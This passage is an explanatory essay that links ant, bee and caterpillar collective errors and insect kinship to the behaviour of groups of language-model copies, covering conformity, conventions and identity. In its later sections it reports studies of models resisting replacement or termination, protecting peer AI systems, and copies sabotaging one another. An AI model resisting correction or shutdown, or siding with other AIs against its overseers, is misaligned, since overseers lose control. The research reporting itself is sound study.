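Strong stop signalling can also cause errors. When one site is somewhat better, moderate signalling increases its advantage. With stronger signalling, a swarm that happens to favour the worse site early can settle on it, because that site's supporters suppress the scouts that could have corrected the mistake.

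Ties between more than two sites are harder to break. Reina and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions used by Pais and colleagues, no amount of stop signalling can break a tie between three equal sites. If one site gets slightly ahead of another, the third site's signals reach more of the leader's supporters and shrink the lead. Reina and colleagues therefore strengthened recruitment and stop signalling together, relative to independent discovery and giving up. Three-way ties could then break, but the signalling needed to rule out a lasting tie grew roughly with the square of the number of sites.

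In this revised model too, strong signalling was risky when the sites differed in quality. With three sites, one twice as good as the others, weak signalling always led to the best site, while strong signalling could lead to any of them. Reina and colleagues suggest that a swarm could start with little signalling and slowly increase it, so that the better site gains an advantage before the outcome becomes hard to reverse.

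### Moving again after a bad choice

Some errors become visible only after a colony has moved, such as settling in a mediocre nest or splitting between two. Rock ants can then move again, and they will leave even an intact nest if they find a sufficiently better one.

Stroeymeyt and colleagues offered ant colonies two identical good nests. All 33 colonies split when they knew neither nest beforehand, and 29 of the 33 split when they already knew one of them. By the researchers' strict definition, a colony had split unless all its brood was in one nest. Split colonies only occasionally reunited within 24 hours.

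Colonies did better when one nest was good and the other mediocre. After 24 hours, all 22 colonies that had explored both nests in advance were together in the good one, as were 17 of the 22 that hadn't. Ants in the worse nest have a reason to leave, whereas ants in either of two equal nests may be satisfied where they are. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't follow the colonies with equal nests as systematically.

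In simulations by Masuda and colleagues, colonies that had several equally good nests to choose from finished moving sooner if they sent out more scouts or if ants began recruiting earlier, but they also ended up more scattered. A colony in an emergency may therefore accept a split and reunite later.

### Trails that ants cannot leave

Black garden ants, *Lasius niger*, recruit nestmates to food by leaving a chemical trail on the way home. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012) describes a classic experiment in which colonies that had started using a poor feeder couldn't switch when a better one became available. Each ant lays a trail only if she has found food, so recruits check that the trail leads to food, but not whether there is better food elsewhere.

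A made-up example shows how the same feedback can produce both a good choice and a bad one. Suppose ants choose each of two trails with probability proportional to the square of its strength. An ant leaves two units of scent after visiting a good feeder and one after visiting a poor one. If the first 100 ants find no trails and split equally, they leave 100 units on the way to the good feeder and 50 on the way to the poor one. The next ants choose the trail to the good feeder 80% of the time, and that trail's lead keeps growing.

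Now suppose the poor feeder was there first and its trail has 100 units, while a few scouts have left 10 units on the way to the good one. Of the next 100 ants, 99 take the old trail and add 99 units, and one takes the new trail and adds two. The old trail's advantage was 10 to 1 and is now more than 16 to 1, even though every ant responds to the better food as before.

Nothing in this example's feedback makes successful ants look elsewhere. Grüter and colleagues tested whether crowding could do this. They gave six colonies two identical feeders and varied the number of feeding holes, each with room for up to eight ants. With one hole per feeder, the ants divided about equally between the two. With 9 or 27 holes, most used the same feeder, and in 11 of 12 trials this was the one that had been ahead after five minutes.

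In another experiment, the researchers added a second feeder with three times as many holes 15 minutes after the first. Crowding at the first feeder allowed colonies to move most of their foragers to the second. In the accompanying simulation, ants that couldn't reach the food wandered off and sometimes found the other feeder. The second feeder was better only because it had more room, so the experiment doesn't show that crowding would always help colonies find sweeter food. Crowding may still explain why ants seem more flexible in nature than in laboratories, where a feeder often has room for everyone.

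Fading scent may not be enough to correct an ant colony's error, because ants on a busy trail keep renewing it, and it may never fade enough to give another trail a chance. A scout bee, by contrast, loses interest however many others dance for her site. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* reports that short-lived trails suit food sources that come and go, while long-lived trails suit lasting ones. But in the simulation by Grüter and colleagues, colonies could switch even if the scent didn't decay at all.

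Leafcutter ants seem to have a similar problem switching to shortcuts. According to *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails*, once a trail was well established, a few workers that happened to take a shorter route couldn't lay enough scent to compete with it. Groups of language models can also become locked into an established choice.

When a colony is stuck on a poor trail, its preference for the poorer feeder depends on scent left on the ground. The preference can look like a group-level goal, because most ants would keep going to that feeder even if a researcher moved some of them to the other one. Grüter and colleagues covered their apparatus with paper and replaced it after each trial, so that old scent couldn't affect the next one. If replacing the paper during a trial ended the preference, the colony would have had a habit rather than a goal.

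### Army ants that circle until they die

Army ants can get stuck in a worse way. If a group loses the main trail, its members may follow one another in a circle, which biologists call an ant mill. *Now popularly referred to as a "death spiral"* (2010), a blog post, quotes an account of a mill that the naturalist William Beebe saw in Guyana. The mill measured 1,200 feet around, and each ant took two and a half hours to complete a circuit. They circled for two days, and many died of exhaustion. Eventually a few workers strayed from the trail, and the other survivors followed them into the forest.

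Following the ant ahead normally helps army ants stay together and reach food that only some of them have found. In a mill, the ants walk in a circle, so the leaders are also following. Each lap adds evidence that this is the right way, but all of it comes from the ants in the circle. A recruited bee can reject a cavity once she reaches it, but an ant in a mill has no destination to inspect, and nothing makes her lose interest in the trail over time.

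Processionary caterpillars can get trapped in the same way. *Plasticity of collective behavior in a nomadic early spring folivore* retells an observation by the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who watched a colony circle the rim of a flower pot without finding food nearby. Cold stopped them at night, but they started again each morning. On the third morning, the caterpillar in front left the trail and six others followed, but they found nothing inside the pot and returned to the rim. On the eighth day, one caterpillar was blocked by another that wasn't moving and went down the outside of the pot instead. Those behind it followed, and the group soon reached a pine branch.

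Fabre concluded that only the disorder caused by cold, hunger and weakness had freed the caterpillars. Once one of them had left the circle in the right direction, the others followed it to the branch because of the same tendency that had trapped them.

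## What copies share: training, kinship and identity

Members of a collective can have reasons to help one another before they exchange any messages. Most ant workers never reproduce, yet they will die defending the nest, and biologists explain this largely by how the workers are related. Likeness produces loyalty in insects only because of how their genes spread. A model's weights don't spread in the same way, so we can't assume that copies of a model will be more loyal than ants just because they are more alike than any sisters.

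### Why workers serve the colony

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same gene from a common ancestor. An animal's **inclusive fitness** counts its effect on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by r, as well as its own reproduction.

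Male ants and bees develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so a male passes the same genes to all his daughters. Half of each daughter's genes come from him and half from the queen. Two daughters share, on average, half of the genes they get from the queen. Full sisters therefore have a relatedness of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, while half-sisters, who have different fathers, have a relatedness of 0.25.

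Suppose a worker gives up two offspring so that a sister who becomes a queen can have four more. For a full sister, rb is 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is more than c = 2, so selection favours helping. For a half-sister, rb is only 1, so selection opposes helping. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. Selection can still favour helping because a worker who left would raise very few offspring alone, which makes c small.

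Relatedness also explains why workers come into conflict. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son. If the queen has mated with k males who father equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

1/8 + 1/(4k)

This is 0.375 for one father, 0.25 for two and 0.15 for ten. With more than two fathers, each worker would therefore do best by having her own sons, but she prefers the queen's sons to other workers' sons. Ratnieks and Visscher tested this in 1989 by putting both kinds of eggs into honeybee hives. Workers soon removed nearly all the workers' eggs but spared many more of the queen's. Biologists call this **worker policing**, and it is partly why a hive looks united.

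Genetically identical individuals can still need policing. Clonal raider ants are almost genetically identical, and their colonies depend on a cycle that alternates between laying eggs and raising larvae. Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues found in 2013 that workers attack nestmates who disrupt this cycle by having active ovaries in the wrong phase.

### Why identical weights are not kinship

Relatedness is relative to a population. Two strangers share nearly all their DNA, but their relatedness is about zero, because helping one stranger instead of another doesn't make the helper's genes more common. If p is how common a gene is in the helper, in the recipient or on average in the population, then

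r = (p recipient − p average) / (p helper − p average)

When copies of one model compete with other models, the relatedness r between the copies is 1, and Hamilton's rule becomes b > c. When all the competitors are copies of the same model, the formula for r gives 0/0, so relatedness is undefined and helping one copy instead of another doesn't affect which weights spread.

Even a relatedness of 1 would matter only if helping led to more copies that inherited the tendency to help. Instances don't reproduce, and their weights stay fixed while they run. Any concern for other copies therefore has to come from training or context.

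Training can also make copies compete because they are alike. Suppose a model has learned to be loyal to whichever tenant it represents. If two tenants want the housing office's only repair appointment on Monday, their instances will oppose each other. If the model had instead learned to care that the coldest flat is repaired first, the instances would agree about who should get it. In Anthropic's software experiment, three copies with identical weights but conflicting assignments began by sabotaging one another.

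### Shulman's argument that competition favours sacrifice

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition among copied minds would produce something like an insect colony. These minds are emulations, software models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's work. Shulman defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

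Shulman argues first that an owner could get more work from an emulation by saving it when it was most alert, starting a copy for each short task and deleting the copy afterwards. He estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, because people spend so much time tired, distracted or asleep. Owners could also try teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best. If owners deleted copies before experience changed the copies' values, the remaining copies could trust one another without relying on courts. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it.

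Shulman expects that some people would be willing to accept deletion from the start. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death. An emulation that cares only about its own future copies also has a reason to make them loyal. If A will be copied into B and C and cares equally about both, it can best achieve what it wants when B and C care equally about each other.

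Competition would then spread this willingness. Owners would make more copies until wages barely covered the cost of hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage could outbid the others, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford the hardware they needed to run. A country could forbid such practices, but its economy might quickly fall behind those of countries that allowed them. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to dominate unless a global authority controlled the competition.

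The premises about copying fit language models well. Every instance starts from the same saved weights, and operators routinely end instances when their tasks are done. But the instances' willingness to sacrifice themselves is less valuable than in Shulman's scenario, because operators don't normally need an instance's consent to end it. That willingness gives an advantage only if instances can obstruct their replacement, or if they decide among themselves how to divide resources and risks.

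The premise about competition is only partly true. Instances don't earn wages to pay for more copies of themselves. Developers and customers decide which models run, and they usually choose between models rather than between teams of the same model's instances. Selection could still favour loyalty if developers compared models by how well large teams of copies perform, because a model whose instances guarded their own budgets would do badly.

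It is also doubtful that the copies would share aims. Shulman's emulations keep the motives they had when they were saved. Instances of a language model share dispositions but get many of their aims from their prompts.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested how readily current models accept sacrifice. Five agents shared a simulated fishery, and each needed seven units of fish per round. They could write laws as short programs and vote on them. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. Rehm ran the game with eight models and reported results for each model, so the five agents in a game probably had the same weights.

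Removing one agent in time could have saved the other four. But when agents could make laws, only 2.5% of the harshest games lasted all twelve rounds without an agent starving. Across all versions of the game, 16.9% of proposed laws would have removed an agent whom the preview named, and only 1.6% of these passed. For seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own proposal if the preview showed that it would remove them rather than another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own proposals 3% of the time when they would be removed, compared with 85% when another agent would be.

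Rehm also asked models to vote on one fixed removal law and varied a short note in the prompt. One sentence could raise approval of an agent's own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Appeals to the community raised this approval far more than they raised approval of removing someone else. The models therefore didn't behave like Shulman's superorganism by default, but a prompt could produce much of the willingness Shulman expected from competition.

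### Training members to value the team

In reinforcement learning, developers can reward each agent for its own result or give every agent the same **team reward**. Suppose instance A can finish its part of a task and score 6 points while instance B is stuck and scores 2. If A stops to help, A scores 3 and B scores 8. A learns to keep working if it is rewarded for its own score, because 6 is more than 3, but it learns to help if both are rewarded for their combined score, because 3 + 8 = 11 is more than 6 + 2 = 8.

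Developers can also choose something in between by adding B's score to A's reward with a weight w. Helping costs A three points and gains B six, so A learns to help if

w × 6 > 3

or whenever w is above 0.5. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, but developers choose w, and it need not depend on how similar the agents are. Identical copies that train with w = 0 get no reward for helping one another, while two different models that train with w = 1 do.

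A team reward gives each instance less guidance in larger groups. If a thousand instances all receive the team's total, one that does nothing gets the same reward as the rest. Developers can instead reward each instance for the difference it makes, which is the team's score minus what the team would have scored without it. If A and B score 11 in total when A helps and 8 when A works alone, and B would score 2 without A, then A gets 11 − 2 = 9 for helping and 8 − 2 = 6 for working alone, so it still learns to help.

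MAPoRL, a method that Park, Han and colleagues published in 2025, trains language models jointly. Several models discuss a question, and a verifier scores both their answers and the discussion. Reinforcement learning then trains the models to raise these scores.

What a model learns from such training depends partly on its teammates. If they are always copies of it, "help my copies" and "help anyone on my team" earn the same reward, so the training doesn't determine which one the model learns. The same problem affects skills. Agents that learn the cooperative card game Hanabi only with copies of themselves often develop private conventions and play badly with agents from a separate training run. A developer could test whether a language model had learned to favor its copies by putting it in a team with other models and checking whether it helped them less.

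### Do models favour their own copies?

Telling a model that it is dealing with itself changes its behaviour, but does not always make it more cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a game in which each player received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But a selfish instance that expects its copy to choose as it does has a reason to contribute everything, because each would then end the round with 16 points instead of 10.

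In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half of the games, the researchers falsely told each model in its prompt that its opponent was the same model. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed less if they were told they were playing a copy, by 0.4 to 2.8 points on average. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more if told this. After the researchers reworded the prompts and removed the reminder of the opponent's identity from each round, no average difference exceeded 1.3 points.

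A further experiment put four real copies of a model in each game. When told that the others were copies, a Sonnet 4 instance with the collective instruction contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more, while a Llama 4 instance with the selfish instruction contributed less. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. The results show no sign of a general loyalty to copies, though these models are now old.

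Models also seem not to group with their own kind unless something in the context identifies which agents those are. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked mixed groups of 9 to 25 agents, with several agents from each of up to five model families, to elect a leader. The researchers looked for factions, or sets of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and scored how well these matched the families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

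In groups of twelve with equal numbers from four families, the score for how closely factions followed family was 0.06 when agents saw no labels and 0.31 when they saw everyone's true family. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions still followed the labels (0.23) but hardly followed the real families (0.04). Agents also formed factions when the labels were colour names instead of family names. Ants likewise recognise nestmates by the colony's smell, and some parasites get into nests by acquiring that smell.

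Favouritism based on labels may largely disappear when agents have to give something up for it. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave agents arbitrary group names and asked them to divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. Among the models that clearly favoured their own group, the typical gap was about 6 points when agents could keep nothing for themselves, but only about 2 when they could keep points. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 treated the groups almost equally in both versions. Chen's groups were arbitrary, so this doesn't rule out a preference for copies, but it suggests that a preference measured when agents give up nothing by acting on it may be mostly a response to the wording of the task.

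Weaker evidence suggests that models trust their own family more. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed twelve models wrong answers that other participants had supposedly given unanimously. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels and 16.4% when the labels said they came from the model's own family, a difference that was not statistically significant. They adopted it only 6.9% of the time when the labels named another family, a significant drop.

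Models sometimes protect other AI systems without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports this in all eight models tested, especially when the other system had been cooperative in the past. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, compared AI peers with human employees who were about to lose their jobs, and the four models in that comparison protected the humans to a similar extent. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain both results, and neither requires solidarity among AIs or a model that values its own copies.

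### What an instance takes itself to be

An instance might also help a copy because it regards the copy as itself. The boundaries of an individual are sometimes unclear even in biology. Pando, a grove in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from a single root system. Someone cutting wood would naturally count each trunk separately, while someone studying a root disease would treat the whole grove as one individual.

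*The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) describes several things an AI might identify with: its weights, its character, a single conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a line of successive models, or all the instances running at once. An AI that identified with its weights might resist changes to them. Instances that saw themselves as one collective might sacrifice some instances for the group. Identity also bears on how many individuals could be harmed. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

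Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested what happens when training changes the boundary. They wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five identities. In each dialogue, the model describes itself as one of the following: its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. In the weights version, for example, the model ends when no copy of its weights exists. They removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement. They then trained each identity into five openly available models and gave the resulting 25 variants choices about imagined changes to their deployment.

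The variants became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with their weights rejected weight replacement 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, and those that identified with the running instance rejected its termination 52 points more often. Most variants became more willing to accept changes to other parts of the deployment, so this was not a general resistance to change.

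Hao and Ho also described a second deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences. They asked whether it was the model itself, and whether the model would agree to be shut down and let this copy take over its work:

| Model identifies with | Calls the copy itself | Accepts replacement by the copy |
|---|---|---|
| No trained identity | under 1% | 47% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% |
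| Goal | 80% | 95% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% |

Models without a trained identity did not prefer to be replaced by a copy, and accepted an unrelated system as a replacement slightly more often, 58% of the time. After training to identify with their weights, they accepted a copy 74% of the time and an unrelated system 18% of the time. Variants that identified with the running instance never described the copy as themselves.

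These were answers to hypothetical questions, and a model might act differently in a real deployment. Still, the answers show that a few statements about identity can create a preference for copies that identical weights alone did not create. What a model identifies with also determines which systems it counts as copies. Under Hao and Ho's definition, a model that identifies with its goal should see itself in any system that has the same goal. It might then side with a different model on the same assignment against a copy with its own weights on a different assignment.

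The wording of a prompt can also change how a model treats its successor. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models resisted replacement less often when the prompt called the successor a fine-tuned version of them, meaning the same model after further training. Resistance fell by 8.7 percentage points for standard models and 16.5 for reasoning models. Calling the successor a competitor increased resistance by 5 points.

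Douglas and colleagues report that telling an AI to adopt a different identity can change its behavior as much as giving it different goals. They also found that a model's description of itself can shift with the assumptions of the person it is talking to, even when the conversation is about something else. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, which extends their experiments, found, however, that models can prefer to keep a self-contradictory identity from their prompt even when offered a coherent one. The effect was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

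Copies can also have a reason to act alike without identifying with one another. *The Artificial Self* gives the example of a user who tries to manipulate an AI and can rewind the conversation after each failure. If an instance explains why it is suspicious, the user can prepare a better attempt against a version that doesn't remember the last one, so it makes sense for every instance to follow a fixed policy that reveals little. To an observer, this might look like a coordinated defence, even though the instances never communicated.

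If an instance accepts a loss because it regards its copies as itself, the collective has a shared goal, and an overseer could test for that goal by offering a single instance the same kind of choice. But the instance would need the context it has when working in the collective, including messages from other members. The agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 came to call themselves a swarm, and an instance that had never read the other agents' messages might describe itself quite differently.

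## How conformity and discussion move a group away from its members' views

Instances that read one another's messages can change their views as well as how they describe themselves. If each one tends to say what most of the others say, a group can settle on a view its members would not have chosen on their own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this tendency, called **conformity**, in nine language models and worked out when it can trap a group in such a view.

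### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

In each run, all the agents used the same model, and each supported one of two opposing opinions. Most groups had 50 agents. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the opinions all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and wasn't shown its own current opinion. The prompt didn't tell agents to agree or offer them a reward for agreeing.

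The researchers used 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political or social, such as globalism and nationalism, but six were trivial, such as pizza and pasta.

One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups using Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently moved towards the first opinion when they started evenly divided. When 35 of the 50 agents started with the second, some groups still moved to the first, while others ended up almost unanimous for the second. When 45 started with the second, almost every group stayed there. The model and instructions were the same each time, so only the starting opinions can explain the difference.

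De Marzo and colleagues call this **collective misalignment**, meaning that a group holds the opposite of the view it would reach from an even start. Their term doesn't imply that either opinion is right or that the group has violated human values, so it could apply even to a choice between pizza and pasta.

Some groups never got stuck. Given the pair "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups using Gemma 3 27B always came to favour renewable energy, however few agents supported it at first. Groups using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B always moved to "gender self-identification", although Gemma groups could get stuck on the pair that included it.

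### A formula for conformity

Let m be the majority margin, which is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. The probability that an agent chooses A is then

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures conformity. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and a larger β makes it follow the majority more reliably. The parameter h is the agents' own bias. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −h, so if h is 0.2, B needs a lead of 20 percentage points to cancel the agent's bias toward A.

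This formula fitted the answers well for almost all models and opinions. To see what it implies, suppose a group of 50 has a β of 2 and an h of 0.2:

| Agents supporting A | Chance that the next agent chooses A | Support for A then tends to |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (50%) | 69% | rise |
| 20 (40%) | 50% | rise |
| 10 (20%) | 17% | fall |
| 5 (10%) | 8% | fall |
| 3 (6%) | 6% | stay the same |
| 1 (2%) | 5% | rise |

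Support for A rises whenever an agent's chance of choosing A is higher than A's current share. From an even split, the group moves to near-unanimous support for A. But if only ten agents support A at the start, the group usually settles with about three supporters of A and 47 of B, even though every agent is biased towards A.

### When a group can stay stuck

We can calculate how strong a bias must be to rule this out. Support is steady when P(m) equals A's current share, which is (1 + m)/2. Putting this into the formula gives

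m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose the agents are biased towards A, so h is positive, but B leads by a margin x. Replacing m with −x and solving for h gives

h = x − artanh(x)/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Every margin at which the group could be stuck therefore goes with one value of h. The largest such value is the strongest bias against which a group can be stuck. To find it, we set the derivative of the right-hand side to zero:

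1 − 1/[β(1 − x²)] = 0, so x² = 1 − 1/β

Calling this value of x s, the critical bias is

h_c = s − artanh(s)/β, where s = √(1 − 1/β)

A group can stay stuck only if its bias is weaker than h_c. If β is 1 or less, the right-hand side of the equation for h is never positive, so a biased group can't get stuck. If β is 2, s is 0.71 and h_c is 0.71 − 0.88/2, or about 0.27.

The last column below translates the critical bias into how often an agent with that bias would choose A if the group were evenly split:

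| Conformity (β) | Critical bias (h_c) | Chance of choosing A at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

When conformity is strong (β = 3), a group can be stuck on B even if its agents would choose A nine times out of ten in an evenly split group.

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another and with an outside field. They call a stuck state like this one **metastable**, because it lasts a long time but not necessarily forever. In a finite group, enough agents could choose A by chance to move the group out of this state, though this may take a very long time.

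To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs of opinions for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of agents supporting the opinion the model disfavoured. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from those where they recovered.

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs were in the region where groups can get stuck. The figure was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% for GPT-5 mini, which are small versions of Gemini and ChatGPT.

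They expect the problem to grow as models improve, because more capable models follow the majority more closely. Their comparison only partly supports this. In three model families, the larger of two models usually conformed more, but the difference was large only in Qwen 2.5. In the other two families, the larger model also had a slightly stronger bias, and a stronger bias makes a group less likely to get stuck.

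### Answers with nothing at stake

An agent in these experiments had almost nothing to base its answer on except the list. It had no facts to check, nothing depended on its answer, and it couldn't see what it had supported before. It couldn't abstain or answer that the matter was more complicated, because the researchers discarded any reply that didn't name one of the two opinions. They also turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. In these respects, the agents resemble the scouts in the honeybee model that mimic other dancers without judging the site. The experiments isolate conformity well, but they probably overstate how much members of a group would conform if they could investigate a question.

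Conformity may be much weaker when a question has a right answer. In the experiment on trust described earlier, models adopted a unanimous wrong answer from unlabelled participants only 13.3% of the time. If the rate were that low for every question, a group couldn't stay stuck on a wrong answer, because most agents would reject it even when everyone else supported it. But 13.3% is an average, so models might still give in nearly always on some questions, and a group could get stuck on those.

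De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt, presenting the list as, for example, a survey or a group discussion. The S-shaped curve remained, although β and h changed enough that a group might get stuck on a given pair with one wording but not another. Varying the randomness of the models' word choice made little difference.

### Memory that no member has

A group can also keep an opinion after the outside influence that led to it is gone. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always supported the same opinion, to groups of 50 and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents moved a Gemma group to "biological sex classification", and it stayed there after they left. On energy, the group returned to supporting renewable energy once the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

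The researchers then gradually changed the number of stubborn agents from 30 supporting one side of the gender pair to 30 supporting the other, and back again. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before. This dependence on the past is called **hysteresis**. It also occurs in iron, which can stay magnetised after the magnet is removed.

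The group therefore has a kind of collective memory, although no agent remembers anything. Its past is stored in the agents' current opinions, which the next agent sees and usually repeats. An ant trail can outlast its usefulness in much the same way, except that its memory is stored as scent on the ground.

Tipping a group can be much harder in one direction than in the other. In the example with a β of 2 and an h of 0.2, the researchers' equations show that it takes about 20 stubborn supporters of B to tip a group of 50 from A to B, but only about two stubborn supporters of A to tip it back. So a group stuck against its members' bias may be easy to free if someone notices.

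For some pairs of opinions, stubborn agents tipped the group even when they made up less than 10% of it. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority could have the same effect by posting more often than everyone else.

### Why a stuck opinion is not yet a goal

A stuck group tends to return to its opinion after a small disturbance. If someone switched five of the 47 supporters of B in the example to A, support for B would tend to return to about 47. The instances in the imaginary housing office restored their ranking in the same way.

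But the winning opinion had no consequences in the experiment, so the researchers couldn't test whether the group would change its behaviour if the consequences changed. The formula describes agents that react to the current majority in a fixed way. As long as they do, the group, like the twenty thermostats, has a habit rather than a goal.

A follow-up could let the majority decide which of two projects receives money, then secretly swap the projects' labels and show the agents the results. A group that had come to pursue one of the projects should switch its vote to keep the money going to it.

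### How copies settle on a convention

A group can settle on a common choice even if its members don't see the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents played a naming game in random pairs, each picking a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five games but were not told in the prompt that they belonged to a larger group.

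In groups of 24, every agent eventually used the same letter. With three of the four models, this took no more than about 15 rounds of 24 games each. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on a single letter. The rewards encouraged agents to match their current partner, so the group-wide convention was a by-product.

Two of the objections to the opinion study don't apply to this experiment, because its agents had a memory and something to gain. However, they could gain only points in a game, and the prompt described the model's task as predicting what a player would choose instead of addressing the model as the player.

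#### A bias that appears in the third game

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, although all were equally good. This partly reflected the models' own preferences, but groups also favoured one letter when an agent without memory showed no detectable preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a version with only two letters, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1 70B. In their first game, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. They almost always repeated their letter after a success and almost always switched after a failure. Both letters were equally likely to succeed, so agents still had no overall preference in the second game. In the third game, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

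The preference came from how the model responded to certain histories. After failing twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M, the letter its last partner used, 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, a neutral agent would choose Q just as often, but this model chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents that favoured M made M more successful for their partners, so M's advantage grew.

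The group's bias thus had a source in the individual model, but testing the model without a history would have missed it. A single instance shows the bias when given the kind of history that the group's interactions normally produce. Such a bias is easier to find than one that exists only in the group, but a tester would need to know which histories to try.

#### How many dissenters it takes

Once a group had a convention, the researchers added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B. Conventions that the model favoured were harder to overturn. Some Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the letter the model disfavoured even when no dissenting agents were added. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

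According to Lee and colleagues, experiments like this fall short of a real society partly because the agents are nearly identical and have few objectives of their own. Each agent wants points, and any letter earns them if the agent's partners choose it too. A group that settles on M has found one way to earn points, so its convention is better evidence of an unplanned means than of an unplanned goal.

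### Why larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the naming game to study the effect of group size. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose one of two words over the other, given each of the 1,365 possible histories. This let them simulate very large groups without running the model for every choice, and they checked that the simulations closely matched groups of real instances.

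The words came from eleven pairs known to reveal social bias in language models. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a preference that agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse one. For example, a single Llama 3.1 instance preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one instance or a few would have led to the wrong prediction for larger groups.

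The direction also depended on the model. Groups using Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while those using GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single instances of all four had nearly the same initial preference.

As groups grew, one word won more and more reliably. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", groups settled on "African" with the following probabilities:

| Agents in the group | Probability of settling on "African" |
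|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | about 100% |

Early luck has more influence in a small group, where a few matching choices can settle the outcome. In a large group, chance differences mostly cancel out, so even a slight tendency in how the model responds to its history can decide the outcome. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time has a 51.5% chance of coming up heads in a majority of 3 tosses, but about a 98% chance in a majority of 10,001.

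The group size at which the result becomes certain was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. A few large groups never agreed.

These groups started with no history. If most members had started with the other word, that majority might have held, because both conventions were stable for many combinations of model and words. Larger groups are therefore more predictable from a neutral start, but they won't necessarily recover from a bad start.

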